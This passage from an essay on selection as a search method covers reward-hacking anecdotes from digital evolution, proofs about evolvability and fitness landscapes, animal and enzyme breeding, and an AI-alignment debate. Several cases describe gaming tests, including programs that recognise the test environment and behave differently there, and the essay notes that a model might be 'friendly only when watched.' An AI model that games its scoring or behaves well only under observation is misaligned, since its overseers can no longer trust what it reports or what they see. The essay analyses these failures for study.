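Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always score by stopping at a new spot outside, without learning anything about the maze. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100. In the original maze, the designer's walls had helped the search by limiting the number of different things a robot could do.

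The experimenter also has to decide what counts as different behavior. Comparing robots by their final position suited a task about reaching a place. When the researchers compared them only by their distance from the exit, two robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as the same, and the success rate fell to 11 of 40. Surprisingly, performance stayed about the same when they recorded each robot's position 200 times during a trial instead of only at the end.

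Novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, and Lehman and Stanley doubt that it would suit tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like a wall or the laws of physics limits the possible behaviours. People who use it must still be able to recognise success, even if they cannot measure progress. The program checks whether each robot has reached the exit, so that it can stop when one has.

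### High scores without the goal

In the hard maze, selection for closeness to the exit failed visibly, because the robots' scores stopped rising short of the exit. A more awkward failure is reward hacking, in which a variant scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the designed goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of reward hacking from people who had run such experiments.

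In 1994 Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures made of jointed blocks to walk or crawl, so he measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and moved by falling over, some with a somersault to travel farther. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed. Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that jumped, and measured the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and got a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which fell over and swung its foot into the air.

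GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by mutation and selection, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, researchers wanted a program that sorted numbers, and they tested whether its output was in order. The winning variant always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another trial, the score compared each variant's output with files that held the right answers. One variant deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every variant a perfect score.

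Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. He tested programs in a simulator and penalised large forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing.

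Charles Ofria was studying how Avida's programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted their copying speed to stay constant. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds still rose. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs but copied quickly everywhere else. This required no foresight, because the test removed every faster mutant except those that happened to be slow during the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they often passed by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the real population.

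These cases come from a collection of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions because they were striking, so they don't show what share of experiments go wrong. But they do show why running more trials doesn't fix the problem. Falling over takes far less coordination than walking, and an empty list is easier to produce than a working sorting program. When the flaw is closer to the starting point than the goal is, a longer search is only more likely to find the flaw. The same thing happens when language models write the variants.

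Most of the researchers eventually got what they wanted by examining the winners and correcting how they were scored. This works as long as someone can recognise a bad winner and is willing to continue. One group of physicists wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

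Peter Bentley succeeded in evolving tables, although professional designers had told him that evolution could never invent even a table, partly because nobody could say how to score one. He scored separately whether the top was flat, whether the object stayed upright with a weight on it, and whether it was light enough to carry, so a design could earn credit for one property before it had the others. These scores reflected his knowledge of what a table is for, but he did not specify legs or any other parts. From random starting shapes, the search produced several working tables, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. Someone built one of the tables, and it was still in use nearly two decades later.

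## What can be proved about which targets selection reaches

Experiments like Bentley's with tables can show that selection can reach a goal, but when a run fails, a longer one might have succeeded. Showing that selection can't reach a goal therefore requires a proof, which needs a mathematical model of selection.

### Valiant's model of evolution

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built the best-known model of this kind. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism meets conditions described by n yes-or-no variables, x1 to xn, each of which might record whether a cell is making a certain protein. Every combination of values has a best response, also yes or no, such as whether to make one further protein. The complete list of best responses is the target. The organism carries a hypothesis, which is its own rule for responding, and its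 performance is

(share of right responses) − (share of wrong responses).

A perfect hypothesis scores 1, and tossing a coin scores about 0.

In each generation, mutation produces variants of the current hypothesis, and each is scored on a random sample of conditions. If any variants outscore the current hypothesis by at least a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, selection picks at random among the variants that score about as well as the current one, so the hypothesis can change even when no variant is clearly better.

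The selection rule uses only the average scores, so it can't choose mutations based on which conditions a hypothesis got wrong. Valiant argues that this is realistic, because the relation between genes and behaviour may be far too complicated for mutation to use such details.

A class of targets counts as evolvable if the process can, with high probability and feasible resources, get close to any target in the class from any starting hypothesis. The definition covers whole classes because a designer who knew the target could put it on the list of mutations. Resources are feasible if the number of variants, the sample size and the number of generations all stay below some polynomial in n, the number of variables, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Polynomials grow far more slowly than exponentials. With 100 variables, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10^30.

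### One target with a path and one without

Suppose each variable is a random bit, equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no). One target is "x1 and x2 and x3", for which the correct response is yes only when all three bits are 1. Another is a parity, for which the correct response is yes when the number of ones among x1, x2 and x3 is odd. The table shows the share of correct responses for hypotheses of the same type as each target.

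| Bits in the hypothesis | Target "x1 and x2 and x3" | Target "odd number of ones among x1, x2, x3" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12.5% | 50% |
| x1 | 62.5% | 50% |
| x1, x2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| x1, x2, x3 | 100% | 100% |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 93.75% | 50% |

In the middle column, the hypothesis with no bits always answers yes, which is right one time in eight. Adding each correct bit raises the score. Adding an irrelevant bit can raise it too, since "x4" alone is right half the time. This does no lasting harm, because once the three correct bits are in place, dropping x4 improves the score from 93.75% to 100%.

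Valiant proved that this works for every target that joins some of the variables with "and". The number of generations grows only slightly faster than n, the number of variables, and about n² variants are enough in each. The proof uses a much larger number of experiences per variant, around (n/ε)⁶, where ε is the permitted error. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, that is on the order of a trillion. The proof does not show that so many are necessary, but a polynomial limit can still be too large to be practical.

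Allowing "not" in the hypotheses can keep selection from reaching the target. For the same target, the starting hypothesis "not x1 and not x2 and not x3" is right 75% of the time. Adding "and x4" raises this to 81.25%, and each further condition makes the hypothesis answer yes less often. It approaches a hypothesis that never answers yes, which is right 87.5% of the time but contains none of the target's conditions. Valiant could repair the proof by always starting from the hypothesis that answers yes to everything, so whether selection reaches a target can depend on where it starts.

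In the parity column, only the exact answer scores above chance. Two parities that use different sets of bits agree when the bits in only one of the sets contain an even number of ones, and with random bits this happens exactly half the time. A hypothesis with 49 of the 50 relevant bits therefore scores no better than one with none. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of bits, and the search can find the right one only by chance.

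### Why a cleverer hypothesis doesn't help

A designer might hope to escape by using hypotheses that are not parities. Valiant rules this out with an earlier theorem by the computer scientist Michael Kearns, and the core of the argument is short. Write yes as +1 and no as −1. Performance is then the average of the target's value times the hypothesis's value, which measures their correlation. All 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated with one another, and it follows that for any hypothesis h,

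(correlation of h with the first parity)² + ... + (correlation of h with the last parity)² = 1.

So no hypothesis can correlate noticeably with more than a few parities. A hypothesis's squared correlation, averaged over all parities, is 1/2ⁿ. With 100 bits, a typical correlation is about 1 in 10^15, and distinguishing it from zero would take around 10^30 experiences. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one needs no unproven assumption, but it does require the bits to be random and balanced. If ones were much more common than zeros, different parities would be correlated, and a partly right hypothesis could stand out.

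Parity is easy to compute, and someone who can inspect individual examples can learn it quickly. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all 100 bits by elimination, as in school algebra. Averaging the examples into a score destroys the information this method uses.

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated Valiant's process with up to 50 variables. Parity evolved with five variables, where there are only 32 sets of bits to try, but scores stayed flat with ten or more. Targets built with "and" usually evolved in a single generation. The test probably contributed to that success, because a long chain of "ands" is almost never true, so two quite different chains agree nearly all the time.

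Some failures do depend on the form of the hypotheses. Valiant considers targets of the form "at most b of these variables are on". Under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, these targets are not evolvable for all patterns of input when the hypotheses have the same form as the target. Hypotheses of a different form might still succeed, much as a different coding of numbers made the search for 8 succeed.

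### Correlations and gradient descent

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman worked out exactly what a process like Valiant's can learn. He considered a learner that never sees an example but can choose any function of the inputs and ask roughly how well it correlates with the target. He proved that a class of targets is evolvable if and only if such a learner can learn it with feasible effort. For any successful learner of this kind, the proof constructs hypotheses and mutations that imitate it.

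Selection can therefore do more than the image of a blind walk suggests, because a well-chosen set of mutations can carry out a sophisticated procedure. But a mathematician designs those mutations, and Feldman's theorem gives no reason to expect them in nature or in a program that makes random changes.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, gets more information from each round than selection does. It computes one number for each of the network's parameters, measuring how that parameter affects the error, and then moves all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Selection gets only one number per variant. For parity, the extra numbers hardly help. If the error is the squared difference between output and target, the only part of each number that depends on the target is a correlation between the target and some function of the inputs. The sum of squares above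 limits all these correlations together. For a parity drawn at random from those on 100 bits, the average gradient points in almost the same direction whichever parity it is, and the noise from sampling examples hides the difference.

The limit doesn't cover two cases. Parities of a few bits remain learnable, since there are only 161,700 ways to choose three bits from 100. In practice, developers also compute gradients from small batches of examples, which preserve some of the detail that a full average loses. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parity, if someone constructs the network suitably in advance. As with Feldman's mutations, the construction builds the learning procedure into the starting point.

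### Scoring the intermediate steps

A teacher can remove the difficulty by scoring intermediate answers as well as the final one. Suppose the target is the parity of 50 bits out of 100, and the teacher also supplies the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on. To find the first two, the learner can test all 4,950 pairs of bits, and only the right pair will match every time. Each later step adds one bit to a parity the learner already has, so there are at most 98 candidates to test. The whole search takes fewer than 9,000 tests, compared with about 10^29 ways to choose 50 bits from 100.

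Language models can use such steps because they can write out their working before they answer, which is called chain of thought. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a version of this result for a one-layer transformer, a much simpler form of the networks behind language models. They showed that training on final answers alone needs a very large number of updates, but that a single update is enough when the training also scores the intermediate parities and supplies the correct earlier steps each time.

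The teacher in this example has to know which 50 bits matter, and so already has the solution, as Dawkins did when he wrote the weasel program. Intermediate scoring is more useful when people know a method but not every result. For example, someone who knows long multiplication can check each line of a calculation they have never seen before.

Valiant thinks natural evolution also advances through intermediate targets, but without a teacher, a process he calls "evolvable target pursuit". Selection first reaches some simple target that happens to be useful. The result then serves as a new variable that the next stage can use to build something more complicated. Complexity can accumulate this way without limit, provided that each layer is beneficial by itself. Valiant suggests that this is why organisms consist of many small modules with separate functions.

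Whether a suitable series of targets turns up depends on the environment and on what has already evolved, a combination Valiant calls "serendipitous". The theory doesn't predict how often this occurs. A designer has to arrange the series, as Lenski and colleagues did when they rewarded functions simpler than EQU. If only the final function earns a reward, selection doesn't favour its parts, even for a function as easy to assemble as two-bit parity, which is true when "x1 or x2" is true and "x1 and x2" is false.

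### Hills that take too long to climb

Biologists and engineers often worry that selection will stop at a local optimum when better variants exist elsewhere. Kaznatcheev (2013) asks in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* whether selection can reach even a local optimum in a reasonable time.

Selection can reach the highest peak on the easiest fitness landscapes, where each mutation is either always helpful or always harmful, whatever the rest of the genome is like. If the genome has n sites with two possible states each, every uphill walk on such a landscape reaches the only peak within n steps.

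Selection can take much longer to reach a peak once the value of a mutation depends on the others. On a landscape with six sites and a single peak, the fitness values can be arranged so that a walk that always takes the best available mutation needs 14 steps to reach the peak, even though it is only two changes away and both lead uphill. In the same construction with 120 sites, at one step per second, the walk would last about five times the age of the universe. The walk misses the short path because the mutation that raises fitness most always leads away from it.

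Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about another search method to show that choosing at random among the improvements doesn't solve this. Some landscapes have a single peak that can be reached from every point by an uphill route of fewer than n steps, but the average time a random uphill walk takes to reach it still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

On other landscapes, no short uphill path exists. Biologists often use a model called NK, in which each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and on the states of K other sites, and fitness is the sum of the contributions. Kaznatcheev proves that with K as low as 2, some of these landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Even full knowledge of the landscape would not shorten the climb unless some steps went downhill.

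He goes further by making a standard but unproven assumption that no efficient method can find a local optimum in every problem of this general type. If that is true, no evolutionary process can efficiently find one on every NK landscape with K = 2, even with sex, large mutations, downhill steps or a mechanism not yet discovered.

If the landscape can have any shape, the limits are even stricter and don't require such an assumption. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* cites two results about methods that learn only by testing variants of n bits. Finding a local optimum can take around 2^(n/2) × √n tests in the worst case, and finding the best variant overall takes about half of the 2ⁿ possible tests.

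These results concern the worst case, which Kaznatcheev chose to study because biologists had no sound basis for saying what a typical landscape looks like. Most of the experiments he cites mapped only four or five sites, and the largest complete map covered six. Hard landscapes need many sites, so we can't learn from maps this small whether they are common in nature. Lenski's bacteria, whose fitness was still rising after tens of thousands of generations, might be on a hard landscape, but a long climb on an easy one would look much the same.

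A population that never reaches a peak on a hard landscape still keeps finding improvements, which may be enough for a designer who just wants a better engine. Failure to reach a peak matters more when the goal is one particular variant, or when someone assumes that a system has settled because it has been under selection for a long time.

### How much time is enough?

A second group of proofs covers how search time grows with the length of the sequence selection must find. Their results differ greatly because they make different assumptions about how selection rewards partly correct sequences.

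Wilf and Ewens assume the most generous kind, in which every correct letter counts at once and the population never loses it. For a word of L letters from an alphabet of K, the number of rounds is then about

K × log L,

compared with K^L if the whole word has to appear at once. The logarithm is why their 20,000 genes needed only about 390 rounds. They arrived at K = 40 by estimating that each gene undergoes about 250 new mutations a year across the population, and that one in 10,000 is favourable. A round therefore stands for a year, so the model improves every gene in the genome in about four centuries. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many favourable mutations die out by chance, which would lengthen this.

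The search is still feasible when partial progress earns less credit. Arthur considers the case where the letters have to arrive in one fixed order, each useful only after the one before it. If a given wrong letter has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming right in each round, a sequence of 1,000 letters takes about 750 rounds in free order and about 99,000 in fixed order. The fixed order takes much longer for long sequences, but the time grows only in proportion to length. With four possible letters, getting all 1,000 right at once would take about 10^602 attempts.

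*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) analyzes how long evolution takes to reach a target when the fitness landscape is flat everywhere outside it. The sequences use four letters, like DNA, and the target includes every sequence that matches an ideal one in at least a certain share of positions. A random sequence matches the ideal in about a quarter of positions by chance. The search takes polynomial time if a quarter is enough, but the time grows exponentially with sequence length if the target requires any fixed share above a quarter.

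For instance, a target might accept any sequence of 1,000 letters that has at least half its letters right. A vast number of sequences qualify, but a random one has only about a 1 in 10^64 chance of doing so. Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began.

Chatterjee and colleagues also show that several changes to the search don't avoid exponential time. Running a polynomial number of separate populations at the same time isn't enough. Recombination, which mixes the genes of different individuals, speeds up the search at most in proportion to the length of the sequence, so the time remains exponential. The average time is exponential even if the search starts just outside the target, because in a sequence with many correct letters, a mutation is more likely to spoil a correct letter than fix a wrong one, and selection doesn't remove these mutations where all sequences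 are equally fit.

What does work is starting near the target again and again. In the "regeneration process" that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, some mechanism such as gene duplication keeps producing fresh sequences that are only k changes from the target. Most of them drift away, but a few happen to take the right steps. If a single ideal sequence of L letters is the target, the chance that the first k random changes are all correct is

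k! / (3L)^k,

since each change picks one of L positions and one of three new letters. For 1,000 letters and k = 2, that is about 1 in 4.5 million, which is well within the means of bacteria. The time is polynomial in L as long as k stays fixed, even with no selection along the way.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke objects that the exponential search times follow directly from assuming a flat fitness landscape around the peaks, and that one can build a model to give almost any search time. Real evolution has produced new functions within thousands of generations, and by one estimate, since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, 18 human genes have arisen from DNA that did not code for proteins. Wilke regards the regeneration process as close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution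 succeeds where the landscape makes success possible.

Wilke is right that we can't learn from these theorems what real landscapes are like. But even if they are nearly tautological, they are useful for planning a search, because they show that a search over a flat landscape needs a source of starting points that are already almost right, and that more trials are a poor substitute. For example, the duplication that let Lenski's bacteria eat citrate combined two parts that already existed.

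### No free lunch

According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all search methods that never test the same variant twice do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible fitness landscape. On that average, selection is no better than blind guessing.

A small example shows why. If exactly one of eight variants is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one, a failed test rules out only the variant tested, so every order of testing takes 4.5 trials on average. Every order also performs equally well when averaged over all landscapes, because the scores of the variants already tested carry no information about the rest.

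William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution can't be more efficient than random search. Wilke gives the usual answer, that the theorem averages over every possible landscape while evolution faces only biological ones, where similar variants tend to have similar fitness. The same answer applies to engineering. Nearly all the landscapes in the average are random lists of scores, and engineers don't want to build things whose quality varies at random with every small change.

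The theorem shows that a rule that beats guessing on some landscapes must do worse than guessing on others, so a rule's success depends on how well it matches the problem. Goals that people can state simply don't always provide that match. Parity, for example, is an orderly target that takes one sentence to describe, but its average score gives selection no signal to follow.

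## Breeding animals and enzymes: selection with a person choosing

Animal breeders choose a goal without knowing the fitness landscape. They keep the animals that come closest to what they want and rely on the animals' genes for variation. This has worked very well for traits such as growth in pigs and egg number in hens, but less well for traits that depend on how animals treat one another.

### Selecting hens by the cage

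Hens that share a cage sometimes pull out each other's feathers, and the pecking can turn into cannibalism. Many farms trim the birds' beaks to limit the injuries. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* (2024) reports that egg production in a commercial strain called Dekalb XL rose significantly over more than 20 years of selection. But among hens with untrimmed beaks, deaths from aggression and related pecking rose about tenfold.

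Nobody was selecting for aggression. But if breeders keep the hens with the best individual records, a hen can earn a good record partly at her neighbours' expense. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the arithmetic. In a cage of n birds, a hen's genes affect her own output once and the output of n − 1 cage mates, so their total effect is

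(effect on herself) + (n − 1) × (effect on each cage mate).

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine lays 20 more eggs a year than average but causes each of the other eight to lay five fewer. Her own record looks excellent, but the cage's total falls by 20. If the breeder keeps choosing hens like her, egg production can fall even though every parent was a good layer.

In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment that scored the cage instead of the hen. He housed each family of hens with the same father in a cage of its own, then kept or rejected the whole family according to how long the birds lived and how many eggs they laid. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports these yearly results:

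| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose by about 30%. Muir was most surprised by how quickly survival improved, with most of the gain coming by the third generation.

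The table compares hens from different years, and Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so selection may not explain all of the difference. Cannibalism depends heavily on conditions such as light and crowding. In a later experiment, Ellen and colleagues found a 20% difference in survival between birds of the same generation at two locations.

However, a side-by-side comparison supports Muir's conclusion. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) put hens from a line selected for seven generations, unselected hens from the same stock and a commercial strain into 12-bird cages, all with intact beaks. The selected hens fought least and the commercial hens most. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, report that selecting individual hens from the same starting population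 had reduced survival.

Their own experiment with quail shows how much the result can depend on which birds share a cage. They selected for weight at 43 days in two lines, ranking the birds in both with the same calculation, which used the records of each bird's relatives as well as its own. In one line, relatives shared a cage, so a bird that harmed its cage mates also damaged its family's record. In the other, the researchers spread relatives across cages. Weight in the family-cage line rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection, ten times as much as in the other line, and fewer of its birds died.

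Selection by cage scored families on the survival and laying of caged hens, so it did not test how the males fight. When Craig and Muir staged contests between pairs of birds, the selected hens behaved much like unselected ones, but the selected males were more aggressive and dominated unselected males.

The method was also harder to use in a commercial breeding programme. Ellen and colleagues describe a six-generation trial at a breeding company, where breeders housed candidates alone and chose among them by how long their caged relatives survived. The breeders had to choose parents before they had most of the survival data, so selection was weak. Hens from the selected line outlived unselected hens by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth.

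### The Russian foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for a behaviour began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev took 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms and selected for tameness alone. An experimenter put a hand into each fox's cage, and the foxes that responded with the least fear became parents. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation. Within about ten generations, some foxes sought human attention, whining and wagging their tails when a person approached.

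Belyaev wanted to know whether selecting for tameness would also produce other traits that Darwin had noticed in domestic animals, which biologists now call the domestication syndrome. It seemed to. *Human Social Evolution* lists floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and legs, altered coat patterns, a less strictly seasonal mating period and changes in stress hormones. Belyaev had expected such changes but had not selected for any of them. The experiment became the standard evidence that selecting for one trait can change a set of others.

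Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute this interpretation. Belyaev's foxes, often described as wild, descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the late 1800s. Leo Frank, a fur promoter, sent 65 pairs from the island to Russia in 1928, and a 1922 photograph shows him holding a farm fox in his arms. White patches, ears that were slow to stand up and changes in the breeding season had all appeared on the island's farms before Belyaev began.

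According to figures that Lord and colleagues found, curled tails occurred in 9% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and white patches in 12% and 1%. Ears that stayed floppy for longer than usual were rare in both groups, at 0.23% and 0.17%. About 16% of the selected foxes had a longer breeding season, but no pups from out-of-season matings survived. If the same genes caused tameness and the three physical traits, the tamest foxes should have been the most likely to have those traits, but Lord and colleagues found no data on whether they were.

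A few of these differences are large, so selection for tameness may have made some existing traits more common. Chance could also explain them, because in a small population a few parents with curled tails could have many descendants. The breeders brought in foxes from other farms to limit this effect, but it is hard to tell the two explanations apart without more data.

The dispute soon spread from the foxes to domestic animals in general. Melinda Zeder objected to the critique in a letter, *Straw Foxes* (2020). Another letter, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but argued that the critics' criteria were too restrictive and left out features that nearly all domestic animals share. In their reply, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and Karlsson pointed out that many brain-size studies had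 compared domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. One had used Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) accepts that the shared traits exist but attributes them to disrupted reproduction.

The selected foxes did become tamer, and Lord and colleagues agree that they carry inherited differences in social development. But the foxes' history changes what the experiment shows about the power of selection. Belyaev mostly concentrated variation already present in a population that included unusually friendly animals, which helps explain why ten generations were enough. When he tried the same with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and he gave up.

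### You get what you screen for

Foxes breed only once a year. Selection is much faster with enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, because the bacteria that make them can grow overnight and one dish can hold hundreds of variants. Chemists often want an enzyme to work on a substance or in conditions not found in its natural environment, but they can seldom work out which changes to the protein would help. In the 1990s the chemical engineer Frances Arnold developed directed evolution, a method that does not require them to know, and she shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

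The process starts with the gene for an enzyme that already does the desired job, even if badly. Researchers copy the gene under conditions that cause random errors, then insert the copies into bacteria, so that each colony makes its own version of the enzyme. They test the colonies, a step called screening, and start the next round with the gene from the best one.

In 1993 Keqin Chen and Arnold reported using this method on subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins. They wanted it to work in dimethylformamide, an industrial solvent in which it normally loses most of its activity. They grew the bacteria on plates containing the solvent and a milk protein, where a colony with a working enzyme clears a visible ring around itself. They began with a version that had four helpful changes found in earlier work, and three rounds of mutation and screening added six more. The final enzyme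 was 256 times as efficient as the natural one in 60% solvent.

Subtilisin E is a chain of 275 amino acids, and about 10^30 variants have exactly ten of them changed, which is too many to search. But only 5,225 variants differ from a given version by a single amino acid, and if one of those is slightly better, a screen of a few thousand colonies has a fair chance of finding it. The method works because many enzymes, like the phrase in the weasel program, can improve through single changes.

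The field's maxim is "you get what you screen for". Chemists often screen with a stand-in substance that changes colour when the enzyme acts on it, because the reaction they care about is hard to see. After several rounds, the enzyme may work very well on the stand-in but no better than before on the real substance. Properties that nobody screens for can also get worse. An enzyme selected only for speed often becomes less stable, since many of the mutations that speed it up also weaken its structure. The usual remedy is to screen under the conditions where the enzyme will be used, as Chen and Arnold did with the solvent.

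Directed evolution also gets stuck when the value of one change depends on others. Jason Yang, Arnold and colleagues addressed this problem in *Active Learning-Assisted Directed Evolution* (2025). They wanted an enzyme to carry out a reaction unknown in nature, and they varied five neighbouring amino acids, which gives 3.2 million combinations. Combining the changes that worked best individually did not produce a good enzyme. The team therefore tested a batch of combinations and trained a statistical model on the results. The model predicted how well the untested combinations would work and how uncertain each prediction was, and the team used both to choose the next batch. After three rounds and a few hundred tests, the yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93%.

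This is no longer a local rule, because the model can recommend a combination several changes away from anything the team has tested. It resembles the intelligent experimenter Turing imagined, who would not have to wait for random mutations. The maxim still applies, because a better search method reaches a high score sooner whether or not the score measures the right thing.

### Would people bred for friendliness be friendly?

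Some AI researchers now use breeding as evidence about AI training. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training an AI system for a goal will not make it want that goal. One of their main examples is natural selection, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who invented contraception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano had already called natural selection a relatively weak analogy, because developers can shape training deliberately. He considers animal breeding a better analogy and thinks it suggests a different and "much more tentative" conclusion.

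Christiano's example is a programme that breeds humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them. He thinks such people would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. Elsewhere he has argued that breeding for docility is much easier than breeding a species to care about a precise, complicated goal.

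The foxes support the first of these claims, because Belyaev chose a social behaviour in advance and got it quickly with a crude test. The critics' account of the foxes' origins barely weakens this support, since Christiano is also talking about variation that already exists, and many people are friendly. The second claim has no precedent in breeding, because no breeder has produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder, or one that could work out what the test was for.

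Duncan Sabien, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, has replied to the breeding argument in a personal capacity. He argues that selection constrains only the traits it tests. Tigers hunt animals that are bad at telling orange from green, so selection for stripes that fooled those animals could still produce a bright orange coat that stands out to humans. Developers also select AI systems for how they behave in tests, and Sabien expects many different systems to pass the same tests and then behave differently elsewhere.

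He also thinks breeders have an advantage over AI developers. A dog is a familiar animal that can vary only in limited ways, whereas an AI system could be strange in ways nobody has thought to check. Yet even dog breeders, who had a clear target, produced bulldogs and pugs that struggle to breathe.

The bulldog is a weaker example of Sabien's point than the tiger, since breeders can hear a bulldog's breathing. Bulldogs suffer because breeders wanted a flat face, which leaves less room for the airways, and many of them accepted the harm. Craig and Muir's aggressive males fit Sabien's argument better, because the males weren't selected for how they fight and the change became visible only when someone staged contests. The foxes' ears and tails once looked like a much stronger example of unselected change, but Lord and colleagues have cast doubt on that evidence.

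Selection has also had side effects in farm animals. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* (2017) reports that selecting pigs for rapid lean growth favoured lines that were more fearful and more prone to a stress disorder. Side effects can also be harmless or welcome. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment that selected, for one generation, pigs whose genes helped their pen mates grow. The selection had no measurable effect on growth, but the pigs bit each other's ears less and did less damage to tails. The breeding record supports Sabien's claim that untested traits can change, but gives no reason to expect that they will usually change for the worse.

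The writer Zack Davis, who had pressed MIRI for an answer to Christiano, thinks the comparison with breeding favours AI training, because a breeder can only choose among the animals that happen to be born, while developers can specify billions of examples of what a network should produce for a given input. He illustrates the difference by asking readers to imagine trying to breed a dog that speaks perfect English, as language models do. He also disputes the idea that countless strange systems would all pass the same test, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Davis still considers advanced AI extremely dangerous. He thinks the risk lies in the choice of training data, and he expects it to grow once AI systems train other AI systems on data that arrives too fast for people to inspect.

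Sabien accepts that the preference for simple functions is real, but doesn't think it is strong enough to remove the problem. He thinks people should assume that developers don't know how to choose the right data until someone makes a convincing case that they do.

Davis is right about the difference in scale. His example of English shows how much scale can achieve, because ordinary text contains what the developers want the network to learn. The hens show a limit of scale. Breeders had selected Dekalb XL for over 20 years, and more records of individual egg production would only have strengthened selection for the same trait. Muir got a better result by scoring the whole cage, so that the score included the harm a hen did to others. Examples of friendly behaviour have a similar limit. If they all come from situations in which someone is watching, a system that is friendly only when watched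 fits them as well as one that is always friendly.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay that develops Christiano's comparison, is more optimistic. It notes that breeding turned wolves into animals that get on well with people, and that many breeds produced in the last few centuries hardly ever attack humans unprompted. It argues that training should do better still, because gradient descent adjusts every part of a network directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. It also argues that developers have complete control over what they reward. The hen breeders had the same control, since they could have rewarded anything they could measure, but they did not know that rewarding a hen for her own eggs could also reward her for harming her neighbours.

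The same essay imagines dogs bred to be far more intelligent than people, and concedes that they might replace humanity with owners who suited them better. Dogs' affection for people has never been tested in animals that powerful. The essay proposes breeding for intelligence and good intentions together, with frequent checks, much as Christiano proposes having the smartest friendly humans do the selecting. Muir could check his hens by counting the dead ones, but a breeder of very intelligent animals would need a test of friendliness that the animals could not pass by pretending.

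## Human desires and reproductive success

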